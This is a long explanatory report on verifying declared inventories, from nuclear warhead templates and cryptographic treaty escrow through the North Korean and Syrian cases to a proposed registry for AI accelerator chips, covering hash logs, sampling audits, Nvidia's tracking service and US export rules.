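It is hardest to confirm that a declared item is real when the item is a nuclear warhead, because inspectors can't look inside one without learning how to build it. When a state says it has dismantled a warhead, the other side currently can't confirm that the object was real (Danagoulian, *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*).

Researchers have proposed two kinds of test. An attribute test checks whether an object has properties that any warhead should have, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) warn in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that designs vary so much that the permitted ranges would have to be very wide, so a fake could fall inside them. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead of the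 same type. The match can be much tighter, but the recording is useful only if the reference warhead was real.

Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, designed a simple version. A detector sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy ranges. The host punches the 12 expected counts into a card that the inspectors never see, and the machine compares them with the new counts:

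χ² = Σ (*N*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to 12

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in range *i*, and *T*ᵢ is the number on the card. If the card has 10,000 for one range and the detector counts 10,100, which is normal random variation, that range adds 1 to the total. A count of 10,600 would add 36. The object passes if the total is below about 30, and a genuine object would fail roughly once in a thousand tests. In 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, every total was well under 30.

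The machine also displays a hash of the card, which the inspectors write down. If the host later swapped the card or changed a number on it, the hash would no longer match. The card includes random filler so that the inspectors can't work out the 12 counts by hashing possible values until one matches. The hash protects the reference value after the first measurement, but it doesn't establish where the first warhead came from.

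The usual method is to take the baseline from a deployed missile that the inspectors pick. A state that put fake warheads on its deployed missiles would give up part of its deterrent, whereas keeping fakes in a storage bunker would not weaken it. Kane and colleagues add a second method, measuring many stored items that the host declares to be of one type and deriving the baseline from the group.

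Choosing a missile at random doesn't remove the risk. Suppose 40 of a state's 400 missiles carry fakes (the numbers are invented). A single random pick has a 10 percent chance of producing a false template, which every fake of that design would then match. If inspectors instead measured warheads from three random missiles and required all three to match, the chance of picking three fakes would be about 0.1 percent, and the chance of picking a mix of real and fake warheads, which would expose the fraud, would be 27 percent. Three picks would slow the military down more, since each takes a missile out of service.

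The host could also swap the warhead before it is measured, because the host's crew has to remove it from the missile, probably behind a screen, and drive it to the detector. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, a presentation from Sandia to Chinese experts, suggests measuring the warhead as it comes off its delivery vehicle, which leaves little time for a swap. Tewell also says the template itself must be kept under a chain of custody, and Kane and colleagues suggest storing it under a "dual key", so that neither side can reach it alone.

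Some doubts remain even if the first warhead was genuine. Inspectors have to trust the machine that sees the secret data, and Glaser and colleagues say that nobody has yet authenticated one. A fake might also imitate the 12 numbers without being a bomb. Danagoulian's group at MIT tested a method that is harder to fool because it responds to particular isotopes. When the researchers replaced the uranium in a mock warhead with lead, the signal differed from the genuine one by 11 standard deviations. Replacing half the uranium gave a difference of 5.

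Templates also identify only the type of warhead or component. Tewell reports that in a demonstration at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, researchers could clearly distinguish different warheads and components by their radiation but found it very difficult to identify an individual item. Each warhead would still need a tag or number to keep a state from presenting the same one twice.

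### Sealing a declaration before anyone reads it

A full list of nuclear sites is also a list of targets, which is one reason states refuse to write one. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for a state to commit to its whole declaration on the first day and reveal it one site at a time, using North Korea as an example.

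The simplest version would be to publish a hash of the entire declaration, but then North Korea would have to reveal everything before anyone could check anything. The researchers therefore arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. With four sites whose entries have the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the published value is

*R* = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

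To open the entry for site 4, North Korea reveals it together with *h*₃ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The inspectors hash the entry, combine the hash with the other two values and check whether the result is *R*. If it is, North Korea can't have changed the entry since it published *R*. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites.

Philippe and colleagues include empty places in the tree, because a tree of real sites alone could not show that a place is not on the list. They lay a grid over the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, and each of the 151,200 points gets an entry that either describes the site there or states that there is none. Opening one entry takes 18 hashes, which fit in less than a kilobyte. If American satellites spot something suspicious, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry describes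 a site, both sides can plan an inspection. If it states that there is none, North Korea has to let inspectors visit.

Each entry also contains two random numbers. Like the filler on the punched card, North Korea's own number hides short entries such as "nothing here". An outsider supplies the other number, which shows that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it and is not reusing an old entry. The entry for a large site can have a second sealed layer, so that North Korea might reveal the location one month and the number of warheads just before the inspection.

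The scheme prevents a state from changing its list after it learns what the other side knows. Otherwise, the state could cheat effectively by declaring only the sites it knows have been discovered. It can still seal a false list, but it has to guess in advance which sites foreign intelligence has found.

Moving items are harder to seal than buildings. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would agree to freeze its weapons in place while satellites watched for movement between sites. They also suggest that the state repeat its declaration at intervals, with each new signature covering a hash of the previous one, so that each signature commits the state to all its earlier declarations.

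Glaser and Philippe's *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) applied the idea to warhead inventories, and later work has extended it. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could seal a declaration about its missile silos, let a public random number generator choose some of them, and show by satellite that the chosen silos are empty. In Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), each warhead has a sealed "passport", and the state uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without opening the hidden records, that they satisfy the treaty.

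Such proofs can show that the records are consistent, but not that they describe real warheads. Pomper and colleagues therefore propose comparing the passports with data from sensors on the trucks, containers and lifting equipment needed to move warheads.

### North Korea's 90 grams

In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in March 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

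IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plutonium laboratory with pieces of cloth and sent the dust for analysis. Plutonium from a reactor contains the isotope plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the buildup starts again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is

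A / P = 2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1

This gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated all of its plutonium at once, every sample should have given the same age. Instead, the ages pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the nuclear waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

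American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, one of them apparently disguised. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. US intelligence later judged that the country had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The agency knew that the declaration was false but couldn't replace it with a true one. The best remaining record was the reactor's fuel, because the rods' composition would have shown how long they had been inside and whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. In the spring of 1994, operators removed about 8,000 rods and mixed them up, so inspectors could no longer tell where in the reactor each one had been. An agreement that October put off the full accounting until much later, and the agreement collapsed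 before that happened.

Inspectors discovered the fraud by dating dust left in the laboratory. North Korea controlled the declaration and the operating records and had probably cleaned the laboratory, but it seems not to have expected this analysis.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all of them, so the process worked well as a check on correctness.

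Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was far from complete. From 2014 an OPCW team compared it with samples, interviews and documents and opened a list of unresolved issues. The clearest evidence came from sarin attacks in 2017, when Syria should have had no sarin left. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered Syria to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria missed the 90-day deadline. By 2024, seven of the 24 issues had been closed, according to a UN summary of a Security Council meeting.

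Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. By then the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples, and some of the samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. A team that arrived in early May found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. The number of unresolved issues had still risen to 19 out of 26, because each answer has to pass a check.

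In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August OPCW inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the amendment and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026), a story from Syria's state news agency. In Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), the agency also reported the destruction of a first chemical missile in November.

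France told the Security Council in June that the discovery of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden program, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discovery took more than 12 years and a change of government. Inspectors had known for most of that time that Syria's list was incomplete, but they could not find the missing items while the people who had hidden them controlled access to the sites.

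Syria's new government cooperated and reported 75 undeclared cylinders in the Aleppo area, but when inspectors went to examine them in January 2026, the cylinders had disappeared. The army opened an investigation. Nobody from the OPCW had tagged or sealed the cylinders. An accelerator that an owner reports by email could disappear in the same way before anyone enrolls it.

### Applying this to chips

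The sealed declaration could be used for chips almost unchanged. The owner of our 10,000-chip data center could publish one hash covering every chip's identifier and location, and inspectors could then open 60 entries at random. If 500 entries were false, they would usually find at least one. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the other 9,940 entries, which might show a competitor how much computing power a customer rents. Investigators who seized a chip abroad could also ask every owner to prove that its identifier was or wasn't on the owner's list. There are far more possible identifiers than grid points in North Korea, so giving each one a place in the tree would be impractical, but Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures that avoid this.

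If a treaty aims to detect a fixed number of hidden chips, inspectors must sample more chips as the list grows. Finding at least one of 500 false entries with 95 percent confidence takes about 60 checks among 10,000 chips and about 6,000 among a million. Inspectors under the missile treaties never had this problem, because each side had only hundreds of deployed missiles. Remote checks of device keys could cover all million chips with little effort, and inspectors could use their visits for the type tests that have to happen on site.

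Freezing a data center before an inspection is much harder than freezing a missile base. New START's inspectors could rely on an hour's notice because nobody can move many missiles in that time without satellites or the inspectors noticing. An accelerator weighs a few kilograms, and a van could carry dozens out of a data center within the hour. Inspectors would need to have cameras or seals in place before they announced a visit, or to visit several sites on the same day.

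The chip equivalent of the gate at Votkinsk is enrolling finished accelerators at the exit of a plant that keeps inspectors away from its production line. But a missile needs a special truck or railcar, so inspectors at a missile plant's gate can ignore any vehicle too small to hold one. A box of accelerators would fit in a car, so chip inspectors would have to search everything that left, or combine gate inspections with the counts of dies and memory.

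Particle tags would scale well from missiles to accelerators. If photographing a tag took one minute, photographing the tags on a million accelerators would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people. At a megabyte per image, each side's copy of the million images would fit on a single disk. It would be harder to make the resin stick for years to a package that runs hot, under a heat sink that technicians sometimes remove.

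Getting a trustworthy reference is much easier for chips than for warheads. Inspectors can buy a few H100s from ordinary dealers under another name, so the host doesn't get to choose the reference. A model that a state makes only for its own use would raise the same problem as warheads, although TechInsights did obtain Huawei's accelerators. For such a model, inspectors could pick reference chips at random from working data centers, since an owner who filled those with fakes would lose the computing power.

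The largest legal difference between missiles and accelerators is who owns them. Missiles belong to governments, which can open their own bases, whereas accelerators belong to companies that may rent them to thousands of customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model here than the missile treaties because it requires each member state to declare relevant private chemical plants. The OPCW, which implements the convention, inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. Its inspectors look for a few kinds of chemistry at a factory, whereas chip inspectors would have to check every chip against a list.

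The missile treaties were also reciprocal. In the foreword to Pomper and colleagues, the former US negotiator Rose Gottemoeller writes that arms control regimes must be completely reciprocal for all parties to agree to them. A treaty limiting computing power could meet that condition, but export controls can't, because American inspectors visit foreign buyers and nobody visits in return. Buyers accept this because they want the chips, which gives the United States some leverage before delivery but much less afterwards, unless the buyer expects to order again.

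Physical traces exposed undeclared nuclear work in North Korea and Syria. Chips leave no isotopes or contaminated soil behind, so a laboratory can't test an empty rack to learn which accelerators it held three years earlier. The nearest equivalents are records kept by outsiders, such as electricity bills, customs forms and memory makers' delivery records. These are easier to falsify than traces of americium, and companies routinely delete them after a few years, so inspectors should collect them when the registry opens.

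## Protecting, updating and auditing the registry

A chip registry needs a new entry whenever a chip breaks, changes owners or is scrapped, so someone has to run it for years after the first enrollment. A dishonest administrator can swap 500 reference values and record the swaps as repairs, so the registry has to accept legitimate changes while keeping every change visible.

### A log that only grows

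Web browsers have faced a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, and any authority can certify any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for hundreds of names, including Google's, and someone used them to spy on internet users in Iran. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018.

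Each log is a hash tree like the one proposed for North Korea's declaration, except that it keeps growing. Suppose a log starts with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator publishes the root

*R*₄ = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

After four more entries, the root becomes

*R*₈ = H(*R*₄, H(H(*h*₅, *h*₆), H(*h*₇, *h*₈)))

Anyone who saved *R*₄ can ask the operator for the hash of the new half, combine it with *R*₄ and check that the result is *R*₈. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the old half of the tree would no longer hash to *R*₄, and the check would fail. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

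To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes.

A single wrong bit is enough to fail the check. In 2021 a bit flipped in a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The log's contents no longer matched its published root, and DigiCert had to retire it.

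Each entry in a chip registry would record one event, such as an enrollment, a sale or a repair, with a date and a signature.

An inspector also needs to know which entry is the latest. Suppose the log records that a chip went to a data center in Malaysia in 2025 and that a scrapyard shredded it in 2026. Someone with a decoy of that chip could show the inspector the 2025 entry with a valid proof. A second tree, holding the current status of every chip, would prevent this. The hash of a chip's identifier determines its place in the tree, and anyone can calculate the hashes of the empty branches in advance. With a million chips, the operator needs about 20 further hashes to prove a chip's status or to prove that it has no entry. Anyone with a copy of the log can rebuild the second tree and check that the operator left nothing out.

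### Witnesses and readers

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing inspectors one that contains the decoys' reference values and everyone else one that contains the genuine values. Each log would grow correctly, so neither group would notice unless the two groups compared roots.

Independent witnesses can check that the operator isn't showing different inspectors different versions of the registry. Each time the operator publishes a root (a hash of the whole registry), every witness checks that it extends the last root that witness signed before signing it. Inspectors accept a root only if it has enough signatures. Suppose there are seven witnesses and the rule requires five. Two conflicting roots would need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, and two corrupt witnesses wouldn't be enough. The registry would also still work if two witnesses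 were offline. Under a treaty, rival states could each supply witnesses. The witnesses handle only hashes, so they wouldn't learn who owns which chip.

Somebody also has to read the entries. In September 2015 Google, which was watching the public logs for its own name, found certificates for google.com that it had never requested. Staff at Symantec, which then ran several certificate authorities, had issued them during testing. The logs didn't prevent this, but they let Google find it. In a chip registry, a chipmaker could watch for certificates that it didn't issue, and a rival state could look for odd patterns, such as 500 replacements at one site in a week. However, a fully public log would reveal how many chips each company buys. To avoid that, the operator could publish sealed entries and open them only for inspectors, but fewer people would then be able to spot a problem.

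A log can't expose decoys that a test house enrolled at the start, because it preserves a first entry whether or not it is true. If an inspector found one of the decoys by other means, the log would show when it was enrolled and which machine signed the entry, so investigators could retest everything that machine enrolled that month.

### Repairs, replacements, resales and scrap

Suppose that 5 percent (an invented figure) of the accelerators in our 10,000-chip data center fail each year. The owner then has 500 legitimate replacements a year, exactly the number of chips he wants to move. He could report 500 working chips as dead, buy 500 new ones and send the supposedly dead ones abroad without using decoys. The registry should therefore keep the old chip's entry open until someone other than the owner has received the chip.

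Dead chips are returned almost automatically under warranty, since the chipmaker wants the faulty part back before it pays for a new one. Once the warranty expires, nobody else has a reason to ask for it. A chip that won't power up can't sign a random number or report its fused number, so the owner could hand in any dead chip of the same model. To tell them apart, the scrapyard needs an identifier that works without power, such as a photograph of the package surface taken at enrollment.

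| Change | Who signs the new entry | How a cheat could use it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Repairer and owner | Blame the repair when a decoy fails a check | Compare the failure with the repair on record |
| Replacement | Chipmaker and owner | Report a good chip as broken and keep it | Leave the entry open until the old chip arrives |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Sell to a shell company that later vanishes | Have the chip sign a random number at the buyer's site |
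| Scrapping | Scrapyard and an outside witness | Record a chip as shredded and ship it instead | Compare package photographs before shredding |

A chipmaker may repair a returned chip and send it to a different customer, who will look like a smuggler if the registry still lists the chip at its first address. A rule making the last recorded holder responsible for a chip gives anyone reselling it a reason to get the buyer's signature promptly.

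The registry also needs to record why an entry closed. Nvidia's system for checking accelerators does something similar for the certificates behind its reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for a certificate's expiry date, whether the issuer has revoked it, and the reason. For a chip, "stolen", "scrapped" and "replaced" should lead to different responses if the chip shows up in a later check. A stolen chip that reappears may have been bought by someone who didn't know it was stolen, whereas a shredded chip that reappears shows that somebody lied about its destruction.

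### When genuine chips fail

Nvidia has already had trouble with repairs that its reference values didn't allow for. Its accelerators can produce an attestation, a signed report on their own state, which software compares with the values it expects for that model. In an advisory, Nvidia describes a repair for some accelerators of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Diagnostics that run before a customer would return a chip can blow fuses that permanently shut off a faulty memory channel, after which the accelerator works normally and the customer can keep it. But the blown fuses change the values in the report, so genuine chips failed the comparison in older versions of Nvidia's driver software.

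Installing driver 550.127.05 or later fixes the problem. Customers who see failures before upgrading can show the advisory to their security teams as evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip. The advisory isn't entirely clear about which drivers are affected, because its title stops at 550.90.12 but its list continues to 550.113.

Someone with decoys could also use the advisory as an excuse, because an inspector can't tell from a failure alone whether the chip has a repaired memory channel. If the registry recorded the date and blown fuses for each repair, the inspector could compare the mismatch with the repair. A failing chip with no recorded repair, or with a mismatch that doesn't fit the repair, would then need another explanation. The signature should still have to match the device key after any repair, because shutting off a memory channel doesn't require changing the key.

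The European Union's system for verifying medicines has had millions of such failures. Since February 2019, most prescription packs have had to carry a code with a unique serial number. The manufacturer uploads the number to a central hub, and the pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over. The system raises an alert if it has no record of the number, if the details don't match or if someone has already dispensed a pack with the same number.

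Nearly all the early alerts were false. Some manufacturers had printed codes on packs but hadn't uploaded the data, or had uploaded the wrong expiry date. Some pharmacies' scanners changed letters, and some pharmacists scanned the same pack twice. In the first weeks, several percent of scans in some countries triggered alerts. The organizations that run the system later treated about 0.05 percent as acceptable. Europeans receive roughly ten billion such packs a year, so even that rate would produce about five million alerts a year.

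Pharmacists couldn't refuse medicine to several patients in every hundred, so national regulators let them dispense packs despite alerts unless there was some other sign of forgery. Ireland called this period "use and learn" and continued it for years. A forger who copied a real serial number during that time would have triggered an alert that the pharmacist was allowed to ignore.

Suppose a registry lists a million accelerators, including 500 decoys that always fail a remote check. If 0.5 percent of the genuine chips also fail, they will cause about 5,000 false alarms, and only about 9 percent of all alarms will come from decoys. Cutting the false failure rate to 0.05 percent would raise that share to half, and investigators could probably keep up with the alarms.

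The cheapest way to reduce false alarms is to prevent incomplete records at the source. If a test house had to check each chip's signature against the registry before shipping, a missing upload would delay the test house's own delivery. In the medicine system, by contrast, manufacturers caused many of the failures but pharmacists had to deal with them. The registry should also publish the false-alarm rate of each company that enrolls chips. A state that wanted to hide 500 decoys among false alarms might deliberately omit the records of 20,000 genuine chips, and a sudden rise in one test house's rate would reveal this.

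### Checking in both directions

Accountants who audit a warehouse check its stock in two directions. They pick items from the books and ask to see them, then pick items from the shelves and look for them in the books. Chip inspectors need to do both, because they can find missing chips only with the first check and unregistered chips only with the second.

To check from list to chip, the inspector draws random entries from the registry and asks the owner to produce those chips. If the owner has moved 500 of his 10,000 chips abroad, about one request in twenty will fail, whatever he has put in the empty slots. To check from chip to list, the inspector picks slots, crates and storerooms and looks up whatever is there, which finds unlisted chips and repeated numbers. The compliance team that recorded 2,107 servers in the Supermicro case counted the servers on the floor. If it had drawn entries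 from the sales records and made each chip sign, the alleged dummies would have failed at once.

The number of checks depends on how rare the faults are. If a fraction *f* of the entries is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Faulty share *f* | Faulty entries in a registry of a million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
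| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty entry, an inspector needs to check about *n* = 3/*f* randomly chosen chips, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are faulty. The size of the registry hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. At a single site with 10,000 chips and 10 faulty entries, the inspector needs about 2,590 checks instead of 2,995, because the inspector never checks the same chip twice.

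The formula assumes that every entry has the same chance of selection. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and one owner has emptied an entire site. One percent of the entries are then faulty, and 299 random checks should find at least one of them, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites to make those checks. If they save on travel by visiting ten sites and checking 30 chips at each, they have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the emptied site.

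Remote checks help with this problem because they require no travel. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests checking signal delays first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, now that AI can generate a convincing tour of a data center. Signal delays provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a registry has to rely on signed handovers during those periods.

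A sample will also turn up honest mistakes. If 0.5 percent of entries contain clerical errors and nobody is cheating, 299 checks will find at least one error 78 percent of the time. At that rate, an inspector who demanded a perfect sample would wrongly accuse most honest owners. Each fault needs an explanation, within a deadline, that someone other than the owner can confirm, and unexplained faults should lead to a larger sample.

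The inspector should choose the sample only after the owner has committed to the list, as under New START. Under a treaty, each side could contribute a secret random number, sealed in advance, and they could use the sum to pick the entries, so that neither could control the choice.

Avellar says that BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could each do the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. If auditors needed accreditation, one like the allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case would risk losing it, particularly if BIS re-inspected a few of each auditor's sites without warning.

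### Measuring with someone else's equipment

If a test house's machine recorded a cheap decoy as an H100, the same machine will probably do so again, so a second measurement checks the first only if it uses equipment that could produce a different result.

Inspectors need their own equipment whenever the enroller could gain from a false record. Under a treaty, such enrollers include every chipmaker, foundry and test house that the inspected state controls. Inspectors also need their own equipment if someone may have tampered with an enrollment machine, because everything the machine recorded is then in doubt. When only the buyer is under suspicion, the chipmaker's tools are usually good enough.

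The trust an inspection requires also depends on the type of measurement. Checking a signature requires very little, because the inspector picks the random number and any computer can do the arithmetic. A speed test or a fingerprint requires more, because whoever supplies the program and clock can manipulate the result.

The most thorough method is to remove an accelerator from its rack and put it in the inspectors' own server, which the owner can't connect to a genuine chip elsewhere. This is slow, so inspectors could test only a few chips this way. If 500 of 10,000 chips were decoys, testing 30 would give a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 were decoys, the chance would be 26 percent.

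New equipment can also give different readings from the old for innocent reasons. A different camera will record a slightly different surface grain, and a fingerprint based on timing may change with the server's clock settings. Inspectors could measure a few dozen undisputed chips on both machines to find out how large the normal difference is. Better still, two parties could measure every chip at enrollment, each with its own equipment, and store both results.

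### Nvidia's tracking program

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest existing system to a chip registry. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a free service for monitoring accelerators in data centers. A small program that the customer installs on each server collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, its attestation service compares these with reference manifests, which are files of expected values that the company generates with each version of the chip's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

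These manifests describe what a genuine chip of a given model should report. Unlike a registry entry, they don't show which chip should be in which building. The tool also supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but doesn't support attestation on them, although the memory advisory shows that they can produce signed reports.

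*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg) reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with the service if they want official partner status. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies that buy accelerators and rent out their computing power) outside the United States. Nvidia says that customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that its own staff will keep visiting sites after delivery.

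Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimate location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to detect chips moving between two data centers in the same city.

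The service covers just over 100,000 accelerators, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. It covers only machines on which the customer has installed the program. If a customer bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 9,500, the dashboard would show no problem. To notice the other 500, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled chips with its sales. Nvidia also certifies the keys, writes the manifests, runs the comparison and sells the chips. This arrangement is reasonable for catching a dishonest customer, but it wouldn't reassure a foreign government that suspected Nvidia.

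Buyers may readily accept the requirement. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He was less happy about the new US export rules, which he said would add another layer of compliance for honest customers.

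### US law in December 2026

Those rules took effect on November 19. According to Martin, they require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They also cover remote access, because Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't legally import. An overseas data center now needs a license if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, and those already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points on the BIS scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

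A chip registry would do little to enforce this limit, since a banned customer can use chips over the internet even when every chip is genuine and in its registered place. Officials need to know who is renting the chips. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. Nvidia declined to comment.

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, comes closest of any bill to creating a registry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters now want to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense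 Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the act by then.

Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House defense bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. These could be on-site audits, signal-delay checks, or regular statements from a US-based company that all its chips are accounted for. A company that chose the last option would have to control the chips' operation, repair and disposal, which would close some of the gaps that replacements and scrap create.

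The same text says that Commerce "may" keep a record of the chips, with the location and current user of each. It could also require anyone involved in designing, making or selling them to supply the information. But the text leaves several gaps for a registry:

- The record covers "products", which can mean a whole computer. A list of servers would bring back the problem of the sticker and the hair dryer.
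- The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so a chip that someone bought there and smuggled out might never have had an entry.
- Foundries are exempt from the security requirements unless they also design the chips. Commerce could still ask them for information, and might obtain production counts that way.
- Commerce may waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage.

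Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a future treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, examined the March version, but the June text also leaves the record optional. Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", which would let an owner prepare for each one. The March version required the final rule to make companies report when they couldn't confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but under the June text the rule only "may" do so. A registry would lose much of its value if nobody had to report a missing chip.

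In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement on November 30 makes Foster's account easier to believe, although a tool that covers 100,000 chips doesn't prove that one for millions would work.

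CSET also thinks some tracking is feasible. Feldgoise told Tavenner that, of the methods he and his colleagues considered, only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software was not secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal-delay checks always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

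No regulator is publicly known to hold a registry of individual AI chips. Feldgoise says BIS looks for diversion using trade and license data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. The closest things to a registry are Nvidia's records of certified keys and the server makers' lists of serial numbers, and no outside witness signs either of them.
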